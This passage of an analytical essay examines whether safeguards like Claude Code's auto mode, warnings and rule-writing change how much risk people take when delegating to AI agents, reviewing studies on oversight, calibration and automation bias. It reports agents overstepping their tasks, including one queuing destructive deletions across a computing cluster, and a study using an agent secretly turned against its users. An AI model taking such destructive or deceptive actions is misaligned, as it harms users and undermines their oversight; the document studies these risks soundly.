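Participants may have changed their minds when they saw a specific request. Before the simulated day, they had answered questions about examples, such as whether an assistant should read their private messages without being asked. During the day, people who wrote rules saw 56 overreach requests of a kind they had answered "never" to, and approved 24. However, their decisions matched their earlier answers about as often as the decisions of people with automated review did, so changes of mind don't seem limited to people who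 write rules.

Fatigue is a less likely explanation, because people who wrote rules saw about 11 requests on average, compared with 18 for people who approved everything by hand. The rule writers also spent slightly longer on each request, about nine seconds compared with about eight, although the mix of requests was different.

People with automated review provide a better test of perceived protection. They saw the same seven overreach requests as people who approved everything by hand, so "never" rules can't have distorted the comparison. They also knew that the assistant was handling actions it judged to fit their request and would ask when unsure. If this had made them feel much safer, they should have approved much more of the overreach, but they approved 46.1%, compared with 40.3% for people who approved everything by hand. The other comparisons in the study have margins of error of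 11 or 12 points, so a six-point difference could easily be chance. The real effect of feeling protected could also be larger than six points, because hearing that the assistant was unsure may have made people more suspicious as well as more comfortable.

More approvals don't necessarily mean more recklessness. Many people might welcome a call to confirm their flight, and all 31 rule-writers who saw that request approved it. Reading private messages is more worrying, and 17 of the 23 who saw that request approved it. But no real messages, money or files were involved, so participants risked nothing by approving. Yan also gave everyone the same work, so the experiment could not show whether people with rules or automated review would hand over riskier tasks.

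### How much extra use would cancel auto mode's benefit

For Claude Code's auto mode, we can estimate how much extra delegation would add as much harm as the safeguard removes. When Anthropic compared auto mode with paid testers on planted dangerous commands, the testers missed 910 of 1,053 and auto mode missed 116. Suppose a user who reviews requests as poorly as the testers did switches to auto mode and stops reviewing altogether. If we write a for the number of actions the agent attempts, harm stays the same when

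0.864 · a (by hand) = 0.110 · a (auto mode)

so the agent could attempt about 7.8 times as many actions (910 ÷ 116) before expected harm returned to its old level. Sampling error alone would allow anything from about 6.6 to 9.3.

This break-even point depends heavily on how well the user was checking before. The table assumes that auto mode always misses 11% of dangerous actions.

| Share of dangerous actions the user caught before | Number of actions at which harm is unchanged |
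|---|---|
| None | 9.1 times as many |
| 13.6% (the testers) | 7.8 times as many |
| 50% | 4.5 times as many |
| 89% | The same number |
| 95% | Less than half as many |

A careless reviewer has a lot of room to delegate more, while a very careful one has none.

The calculation also assumes that dangerous actions stay equally common and equally harmful. If the agent's mistakes do twice as much harm because the user has moved it to more valuable files, the break-even point for someone like the testers falls from 7.8 times as many actions to 3.9. Summer Yue's move to a real inbox may well have multiplied the possible loss by more than 7.8.

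The break-even point also depends on the mix of dangerous actions. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but real overreach can look like ordinary work. The early version of auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions. If people missed subtle cases about as often as the testers missed obvious ones, the break-even point would be about 5.1. If people missed them more often, it would be a little higher.

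We know little about how much more people delegate in auto mode. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, auto mode users submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed batches of code changes. If risky actions also rose by 25%, users would lose only about 4% of auto mode's safety benefit. But the number of pull requests doesn't show what the agent had access to or how many actions it took, which could be ten or a thousand per request. Some of the increase may also be because more productive developers adopted auto mode sooner.

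More output wouldn't show that people felt safer, either, because auto mode lets agents keep working when nobody is there to approve commands. Nuro, a company that uses auto mode in research and engineering, leaves agents running overnight and reviews their work in the morning. But its engineers could presumably have let agents run overnight with no checks at all. If they waited until auto mode was available, feeling protected was probably part of the reason.

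### Harm in real sessions

The planted-command experiment held everyone's work fixed, so its results leave out any tendency to take more risk in auto mode. Figures from real use include it. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. By its grades, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Serious harm here means harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database.

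This is mild evidence against complete compensation. If auto mode users had given their agents far more dangerous work, we might expect that to raise the second figure, yet it is less than half the first. The gap also held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

However, these percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in about six flagged manual sessions and seven flagged auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the lower percentage but slightly more harm. The systems could just as easily flag manual sessions more often, in which case auto mode would look even better. Anthropic does not report how often the systems flag each kind of session, or how many flagged sessions it graded.

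Users had also chosen their own mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. Early adopters may have been more skilled, or may have avoided auto mode for their most delicate work. Sessions may differ in length as well. If people let the agent run longer in auto mode, a low rate per session is more impressive. But someone who also runs many more sessions could still suffer more harm in total, and Wilde's theory concerns total harm.

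The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody has published a comparison of what the same users let their agents access before and after switching to auto mode, so we don't know whether they gave the agent riskier work afterward. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company, where it is the default. In one, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed hundreds of GPUs' worth of running training jobs. Someone had evidently given that agent a great deal of power, but we don't know whether they would have given it less if they had been approving each command.

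Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If early users of auto mode already did this, they kept some of their most dangerous work out of it, and the 2.4% figure partly reflects their caution. If they didn't, auto mode achieved that figure on work at least as dangerous as what people approved by hand.

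## When experts are overconfident and when they are not

The second claim, that knowing AI well makes people delegate recklessly, usually rests on the idea that experts trust their own judgement too much. Psychologists have tested that idea on auditors, currency forecasters, computer professionals and others. Experts tend to give better answers than other people, but they are often no better at judging how far off their answers might be.

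### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three errors that researchers had often treated as one:

- Overestimation is thinking you did better than you really did. A student believes they got five quiz questions right when they got three.
- Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. A student believes they came top when half the class beat them.
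- Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. If 100 students are each 90% sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored higher, they were too sure as a group.

People who use agents could make any of these errors. They could overestimate how many dangerous commands they would catch, assume that only beginners lose files, or treat a rough guess about an agent's failure rate as a known figure.

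Overestimation and overplacement tend to occur on different tasks. Suppose everyone expects to score five out of ten on a quiz, but it is hard and they all score two. They can tell it went badly but not how badly, so they might guess they scored three. They know even less about how the others did, so they might guess four for them. They overestimate their own scores but still think they did worse than average. If the quiz is easy and everyone scores eight, they might guess seven for themselves and six for the others, which is underestimation combined with overplacement. Moore and Healy show that people can make these errors by reasoning sensibly from poor information, without any vanity.

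Spotting dangerous commands seems hard, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of them. By this theory, the testers should have overestimated how well they did, but nobody asked them to estimate it. We also can't assume that people underestimate the risk of an agent failing just because failures are rare, because Moore and Healy cite several studies in which people overestimated small risks, such as being injured in a terrorist attack.

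Overprecision can make people delegate too much even if their best guess is reasonable. Suppose a user guesses that an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 actions. If they are certain of this, they will plan for one harmful action per 1,000, but if they think the rate could just as easily be one in 10,000 or one in 100, they should plan for an average of 3.7 per 1,000, because the higher rate raises the average far more than the lower rate reduces it.

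### Better answers, same calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. To measure it, researchers can ask someone ten questions with numerical answers, such as how many minutes an agent will need for each of ten tasks, and have them answer each with a range they are 90% sure contains the true number. If the person is well calibrated, about nine of the ten ranges should contain it. If only six do, the person's hit rate is 60% and they were overconfident. A well-calibrated person would do that badly only about 1% of the time, so even ten questions can be fairly informative.

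Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Someone could give nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one, and score a perfect 90%.

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) compared experts with novices by asking 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals the same 40 questions. Half were about the university and half about the IT industry. Each group therefore served as the experts on one topic and the novices on the other, so differences in age or education between the groups can't easily explain the results.

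Experts and novices were both very overconfident. When the answers were percentages, the experts' 90% ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the answers were quantities, such as the number of undergraduates, the experts did a little better, with 43% against the novices' 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this was because the IT quantities averaged 27 billion, and students struggled to give wide enough ranges for such large numbers.

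The experts did know more, as the middle of their ranges on the percentage questions was closer to the truth. That should have raised their hit rate, but they also gave narrower ranges, which lowered it. Suppose a novice's best guesses have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around the truth, and the novice gives a range of 17 points either side. About 60% of these ranges will contain the answer. An expert whose errors are half as large, and who gives ranges half as wide, will also capture the answer about 60% of the time. To reach 90%, the novice would need about 33 points either side and the expert about 16.

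This expert gets as many unpleasant surprises as the novice, but the expert's are half as large, which is an advantage when deciding what to let an agent do. Narrow ranges are also more useful, which may be why people give them. Someone bidding on a house learns little from being told it is worth between $200,000 and $800,000.

Earlier studies that McKenzie and colleagues review gave mixed results. Professional currency forecasters made better predictions than novices but had similar hit rates. Graduate finance students were more overconfident about share prices than undergraduates. Auditors did much better. Their 98% ranges contained the right account balance 93% of the time, and they were underconfident when asked for narrower ranges. But the researchers had given the auditors detailed training in probability, and the auditors could revise their answers. Their judgements were also close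 to their daily work, whereas an IT professional rarely has to estimate statistics about the industry.

Other people may make an expert's overconfidence more dangerous by trusting it too much. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected the experts' ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time and the novices' 48%. They were roughly right about the novices but far too optimistic about the experts. If an AI researcher says they are 90% sure that some agent setup is safe, colleagues who copy it may be trusting that figure too much.

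### When experience deserves trust

Some experts' hunches are much better than others'. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, started from rather different views, but in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting a hunch. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to go reliably with some outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. An experienced nurse can often sense that a baby has an infection before the symptoms are obvious. A stock picker may feel just as sure about share prices but can't develop a similar sense for them, because no reliable public signs exist to learn from.

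Kahneman and Klein also warn that skill at one task may not carry over to a similar one. Auditors who are good at checking money owed to a company may be much worse at noticing fraud. Similarly, knowing how a language model works could be a separate skill from knowing what an agent will do to a real inbox.

Work with agents meets the two conditions for some judgements but not others. If an agent writes code that doesn't run, the developer usually finds out within minutes. After a few hundred tasks, they probably have a good sense of which jobs the agent can finish. They get much less practice at judging harmful actions, which can be so rare or so hard to notice that even a risky agent's record looks clean. If they refuse a suspicious command, they may never learn whether it would have done damage. If an action harms a colleague instead, they may not hear about it for months, or at all.

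The agents also keep changing. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a research group that tests AI systems, randomly assigned people one of two Claude models to use in making the same program run faster. People using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that such abilities are getting harder to measure, even for METR's specialists. A user's experience with last spring's model may be a poor guide to this autumn's. Relying on it could make people too cautious as easily as too trusting, since newer models may make fewer mistakes.

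I think the most likely problem is that users extend justified confidence in some judgements to others where it isn't justified. Someone who has watched an agent finish 300 tasks has good evidence that it is capable but only weak evidence that it is safe, and may feel equally sure of both. Summer Yue's weeks with the toy inbox fit this pattern.

Organisations can do better than individuals here. A company that collects incidents from thousands of users will see many failures that each user would meet only once in years. An employer could also provide the missing feedback by planting harmless test commands and immediately telling people which ones they missed. According to the study *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, practice with immediate feedback reduces overconfidence.

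### Skid training and avalanche courses

Safety training can raise people's confidence more than their skill. In *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill* (1996), Nils Petter Gregersen gave two groups of learner drivers short lessons in emergency braking and steering. One group practised the manoeuvres as skills to master, while the other group's lesson was meant to show them how unreliable their skills would be in a real emergency. When Gregersen tested them a week later, the first group had higher expectations of their own performance than the second, but the two groups did about equally well.

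Skid training could cause deaths if it makes people confident enough to drive on ice they would once have avoided. In 1988, Alf Glad evaluated a compulsory Norwegian course that included driving on slippery roads, and found that men had more accidents on such roads after taking it. Finland made skid training compulsory for new drivers in 1990, and Katila and colleagues (2004) compared people who got their licences before and after the change. They found that training made drivers more confident but did not clearly change the number of accidents on slippery roads. So overconfidence after a course does not always lead to harm. Drivers may feel more skilled and still slow down, or their extra skill may roughly offset the extra risk they take.

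Avalanche courses have a similar reputation, though the evidence is weaker. For *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (2004), Ian McCammon studied more than 700 American avalanche accidents and estimated how much danger each group exposed itself to by counting warning signs, such as recent avalanches nearby. In familiar terrain, groups with advanced training exposed themselves to about as much danger as groups with little training. We would expect this if familiarity made trained people less careful.

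But McCammon's data include only groups that had accidents. Suppose trained groups make 100,000 trips and untrained groups make 20,000, and each has ten accidents in equally dangerous conditions. The accident reports would look the same, even though the trained groups had one-fifth as many accidents per trip. News stories about AI experts whose agents go wrong have the same flaw. Some evidence also points the other way. Birkeland and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that avalanche deaths in the United States had stayed roughly level for two decades while the number of people in the backcountry had grown several times over. Courses may have helped, along with better forecasts and rescue equipment.

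Gregersen's experiment is the most useful of these for thinking about AI, because it suggests that what a course teaches matters more than whether someone has taken one. A course on getting more out of agents might work like his skills lesson, while a course in which people watch an agent lose their instructions might work like his other lesson.

### People who rate their own AI knowledge highly

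The best-known evidence that AI knowledge makes people overconfident comes from *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026). In the first study, 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people who had answered the questions without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people gave similar results.

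Moore and Healy's theory offers one explanation for the overall error. People who expect an AI to be very good at logic will start with a high guess, and won't lower it enough if they can't tell which answers are wrong. People who think they know AI well may start even higher.

However, Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a questionnaire in which people rated their own abilities. Someone who rates themselves highly on everything would seem both literate and overconfident, whatever they know. Other research suggests that self-ratings are a poor measure of ability. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a trial of an AI literacy workshop, students' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how well they managed the AI during a science task or how well they did on it. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mismatch between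 self-ratings and objective tests. So the finding by Fernandes and colleagues may be mainly about confidence, which is only one of the four things people mean by expertise.

People who use AI can also underrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 learners predicted how many of six test questions they would get right. Those who had an AI assistant underestimated their score by about half a question on average, and those without one by nearly a whole question. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Moore and Healy would predict this underestimation if the test was easier than learners expected.

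### Developers who felt faster

Experienced programmers in an early 2025 trial believed AI had sped up their work when it had slowed them down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%.

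These developers were experts in their own code, but not necessarily in AI. Nearly all had used language models, but only 44% had used Cursor, the code editor most of them used in the trial, before it began. Even after spending many hours on the tasks, they got the direction of the effect wrong. METR (2025) thought at the time that people's poor estimates were a more robust lesson than the slowdown.

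The slowdown did not recur in a second trial, begun in August 2025 and reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Ten of the original developers were about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones were about 4% faster. Neither result was statistically significant, but both probably understate the speedup. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Developers who feel faster today are therefore probably right, though they may still exaggerate by how much.

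METR's own staff seem to exaggerate less. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains in value, but METR's employees reported smaller ones than any other group. METR's tentative explanation is that its employees knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it. If so, they resemble Gregersen's second group, who had learned how unreliable their judgement could be. But they may have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI speeds up less.

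This evidence matters for delegation because people weigh the risk of an action against its benefit, though none of it measures whether they take too much risk. In the simple model of delegation with η at 1, someone who thinks each task is worth twice its real value will delegate twice as many, even if they know the failure rate exactly. Telling them about the safeguard's weaknesses would not correct that overestimate.

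### Doctors who had AI training

Medicine provides a more direct test of whether training helps people resist an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken about 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors who saw only sound advice. Since the other three cases were the same for both groups, the errors presumably lowered scores by about 24 percentage points in the cases that contained them.

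Training didn't make these doctors immune. But every doctor in the trial had taken it, so we can't tell whether it made them more or less vulnerable.

Skill in the task itself does seem to help people notice when an AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced ones' from 82% to 46%. This fits the earlier finding that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, but suggests that skill in the task can reduce the damage.

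AI training may also help doctors benefit more from a model's correct advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan who had taken AI training. Those with access to a language model scored about 71%, and those without it scored about 43%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Training is one possible reason for the difference, but the trials also used different doctors, cases and models. If training makes people use AI's advice more, it could help them on most cases but hurt them on the few where the advice is wrong.

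### Who wants to use AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports several studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. They were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities. Their willingness was not because they thought it more capable. If AI knowledge made people reckless, we might expect the most knowledgeable people to be the keenest users instead.

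Tully and colleagues measured literacy with factual questions, so their result avoids the weakness in Fernandes and colleagues' result. The tendency for people who know less about AI to be keener to use it was strongest for tasks like emotional support, and it reversed for tasks that don't seem especially human, such as analysing test results. Sorting files or running commands is probably closer to the second kind, so we can't assume that people who know little about AI will be the keenest to hand such work to an agent.

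The two findings about AI literacy can both be true because the studies measured different things. Tully and colleagues looked at what people know about AI and whether they want to use it at all. Fernandes and colleagues looked at what people think they know, which can differ a lot from what they do know. They had everyone use AI, then looked at how well people judged the result. Knowing how AI works could make someone slower to adopt an agent, while feeling knowledgeable makes them surer of the outcome once they use one.

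Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 people who know AI well connect an agent to their email, and half of those 40 don't check what it does because they feel sure of their setup. Of 100 people who know little about AI, 60 connect an agent and a third of those don't check. Each group then has 20 people with an unchecked agent in their inbox. A researcher who surveyed only people with agents would conclude that experts are more careless, since 50% of them don't check, compared with 33% of the others, but a survey of everyone would find the same rate of unchecked agents in both groups.

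## Whether people who know more give agents more freedom

Someone can be overconfident about quiz answers and still be careful with an AI agent, so anyone testing the second claim needs to look at what people let agents do. Experience is the easiest kind of expertise to study, because companies that run agents can count how often each person has used them. But the claim is about how well people understand AI, and usage records are much weaker evidence of that.

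### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

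One reading is that people grow careless after hundreds of sessions without a disaster. They stop reading approval requests and then turn them off, much as research on automation complacency would predict. Even experienced users did not intervene in about 91% of turns.

Anthropic favors a different explanation, that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users who approve each action can reject a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt the agent. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

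The rise in interruptions is evidence against simple carelessness, because people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. It is weaker evidence that people catch dangerous actions. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common causes were that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) and that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other users already had enough help (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). These reasons are mostly about getting the work done, although some corrections may have prevented damage and the published list leaves out about a third of interruptions.

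People can also interrupt more turns while supervising each action less. A later Anthropic study found that each prompt led to about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert. To illustrate, if new and experienced users differed by the same amount, new users would interrupt 10 times per 1,000 actions (5% of turns ÷ 5 actions per turn). Experienced users would interrupt 7.5 times (9% ÷ 12).

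It is also unclear whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt, since both figures are averages over everyone with a given amount of experience. Suppose experienced users interrupted only 5% of turns in auto-approved sessions, like beginners, and about 12% in their other sessions. If the sessions were equally long, the average would still be around 9%, but most of the extra interruptions would come from people who still approved actions by hand.

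Watching an agent works better for slow mistakes than for fast ones. Someone who glances at the screen can stop an agent that is spending ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program. But a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it, and Summer Yue couldn't stop her agent in time even though she saw what it was doing. Still, people may not lose much protection by switching from approving commands by hand to watching. Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands when approving by hand, so watching would not have to be very reliable to do as well.

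### Other explanations for the trend

The figures for experienced users leave out everyone who quit. Imagine 100 new users, of whom 20 always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 16 of the 20 reach 750 sessions but only 24 of the 80 do, the share who auto-approve doubles from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. This could happen if people who dislike the prompts but never turn them off eventually quit. People might also quit after auto-approving something that destroyed their work. The auto-approvers who remained would then be those who had avoided such losses, and the trend would understate how much people relax their oversight.

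Users who reached 750 sessions were also unusually active. The earliest of them could have signed up only five months before Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. They probably differed from other users from the start, in their jobs and perhaps in their attitude to risk. They had also seen far more permission requests, and may have turned them off out of fatigue.

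The figures for the most experienced users also reflect a better agent, because reaching 750 sessions takes time and Claude Code improved in the meantime. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People who supervise an agent less as it improves may simply be responding to a lower risk.

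Claude Code's settings could have produced some of the trend. At the time, it asked for approval of each action unless the user changed this, so new users started with little auto-approval and could only increase it as they discovered how. Someone who never wanted to be asked might have taken 50 sessions to find the setting. Most subscribers now start in auto mode, so the same study could give a very different result.

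Anthropic raises two more possibilities. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input and so lead to more interruptions. Software is also unusually easy to check afterwards, because people can test code and compare versions before releasing it. An experienced programmer who stops approving each edit may be relying on those later checks, which aren't available to someone whose agent sends messages to clients.

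The two readings are hard to tell apart mainly because Anthropic did not compare how much harm new and experienced users suffered. A careless user and a skilled supervisor would both auto-approve most actions and occasionally interrupt. They would differ in how often something went badly wrong, which the usage figures don't include.

### What people with more experience say they want

Surveys also link experience to a wish to delegate more. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Microsoft developers about how much autonomy they would give AI in their daily work. According to a summary in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), the 448 respondents accepted more autonomy if they had more experience with AI or were more tolerant of risk, and less on tasks where they were responsible for the outcome. The researchers emailed 8,000 developers,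 so those who answered may have been unusually interested in AI.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern outside software. The researchers asked 289 American adults about nine scenarios each, such as booking travel or managing money. People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, even after the researchers accounted for their trust in the agent and how much they expected to save. But someone who wants to automate their travel bookings is more likely to have tried AI for them already, so the wish to delegate may have come before the experience.

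Experience can also make people stricter. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers who use AI coding assistants, describes one who removed his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he had not intended. Another was alarmed to realise mid-session that the agent could run scripts on his computer. People's caution may therefore depend more on what happens while they use an agent, such as whether it deletes a folder, than on how long they use it.

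### People who know the task well

A person can be new to agents but expert in the work they delegate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this kind of skill in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model used each transcript to rate the user's expertise at that particular task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they specify exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice when the script gets an unusual case wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

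In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output. In a typical expert session, each prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. That is 140% more actions per prompt, but much of the gap is associated with other differences between the sessions. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale came with only 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert.

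Actions per prompt measure how much work the agent does after one instruction, not what the user permits. An expert who writes a page of detailed instructions and then approves all 12 actions by hand gives the agent less freedom than a novice who types "fix it" with approvals turned off.

The experts' way of working does seem to produce better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained solid evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Novices achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for the others. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices abandoned it without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else.

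Success mostly levels off after the intermediate rating, although actions per prompt keep rising. If experts delegated more only because their sessions succeeded more often, we might expect actions to level off too. But delegating more may save experts time, which these measures of success don't capture.

Some of the link between expertise and success could come from how Anthropic measured them, because it used models to infer both from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was what the user asked the agent to verify, so a user who asks for tests looks more expert. If those tests pass, they also provide the evidence required for a verified success. Another sign was whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around, so a user could look more expert simply because the session went well. Requests for tests are less likely to explain the gap in partial success, because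 partial success doesn't require hard evidence.

Higher success would justify more delegation only if it came with less harm. Experts set off 2.4 times as many actions per prompt, so they face no more expected harm per prompt than novices if each action is at most 42% as likely to be harmful as a novice's. Experts' sessions fail completely about 37% as often as novices' (8% or 9% compared with 23%). If harmful actions became rarer in the same proportion, experts would face slightly less expected harm than novices. But we have no reason to assume that they do, because an agent can fail without causing harm and can expose a password while completing a task successfully.

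Years of professional experience also seem to make people more accepting of an agent's work. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study by Sarkar in which people with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate. The difference remained after Sarkar accounted for people's role, sector and seniority. With older autocomplete tools, less experienced people had accepted more suggestions.

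Sarkar's study also found that 24 organisations merged 39% more code each week after the agent became the default, relative to eight organisations without access. The rate at which they reversed changes did not rise significantly over the next six months. This is mildly reassuring about delegation in general, but it doesn't show whether experienced developers were right to accept more of the agent's code than their colleagues did. Accepting finished code is also different from letting an agent run commands.

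### IT professionals and a deceptive agent

A technical background is closer to what people usually mean by knowing AI well. In *Are You Sure?*, Li and colleagues had 303 people each complete three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an agent that had secretly been turned against them. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual. The 119 with IT or technical jobs noticed something slightly less often than the others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts check the quality of an agent's answer but trust how the agent reached it.

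Li and colleagues also gave participants one of three kinds of warning. The table shows how often people noticed a problem under each. The task counts are reconstructed from the percentages and group sizes, assuming three tasks per person.

| Warning | IT professionals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 6.8% (14 of 207 tasks) | 9.6% (33 of 342) |
| A reminder with each response | 18.4% (16 of 87) | 21.5% (20 of 93) |
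| An alert that interrupted the task | 22.2% (14 of 63) | 26.5% (31 of 117) |

The percentages must refer to tasks, not people, because only 69 professionals saw the notice at the start, and no whole number of them makes 6.8% (four would be 5.8% and five 7.2%).

The paradox depends mainly on the top row, where the difference could easily be due to chance. If professionals and others were equally good at noticing problems, a gap at least this large would still appear about 24% of the time (p ≈ 0.24). The margin of error runs from professionals doing about 7.5 percentage points worse to doing 1.7 points better. The evidence is even weaker than these figures suggest, because the calculation treats each person's three tasks as independent, and someone who is suspicious by nature may notice problems in all three.

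The gap is in the same direction under every kind of warning. Combining the three rows gives p ≈ 0.17, again without adjusting for repeated tasks, so the result is suggestive at best.

Li and colleagues say the paradox was most dramatic in two tasks that involved code. In one, no professionals noticed the problem, compared with 8.1% of others. In the other, 9.1% of professionals and 13.5% of others noticed it. But these percentages are consistent with roughly 0 of 22 professionals and 3 of 37 others in the first task, and 2 of 22 and 5 of 37 in the second. If one or two more professionals had noticed the problem in either task, most of the gap would have closed. The researchers had also recommended these tasks for people with coding experience, so some of the others may have been skilled programmers.

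The result for education is stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed problems in 4.64% of tasks, and people with less education in 10.68% (p = 0.0028). Chance probably doesn't explain this difference, even though Li and colleagues tested ten factors and seem to have counted each task separately. However, a degree in history or nursing doesn't make someone an expert on AI. People aged 35 or over also noticed problems in fewer tasks than younger people (5.49% compared with 9.43%), and they may be more likely to have a higher degree, so age could account for some of the difference between the education groups.

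Neither confidence nor regular use of AI made a clear difference to how often people noticed problems. People who were confident that they could identify problems with AI noticed them in 8.04% of tasks, and less confident people in 8.89% (p = 0.92). That is not the clear gap we might expect if overconfidence makes experts careless. Frequent users noticed problems in 7.95% of tasks, and less frequent users in 10.26% (p = 0.21). Bad experiences seem to have helped more, since people who had run into problems with AI before, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed them in 9.52% of tasks, compared with 5.04% for people who hadn't.

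Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It reports in one place that about 100 people received each kind of warning, but the results table lists 183, 60 and 60. The education figures imply that people noticed problems in 75 tasks in total, while those in the table above add up to 128. Li and colleagues may have used a stricter definition of noticing for education, but either way these small differences between groups call for caution.

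One of their findings also bears on the first claim. The reminders and alerts helped more people notice problems, but those who still noticed nothing often trusted the agent more afterwards. This happened more under these stronger warnings than under the single notice. Some said the alerts made them feel safer, so warnings could give false confidence to people who miss the problems.

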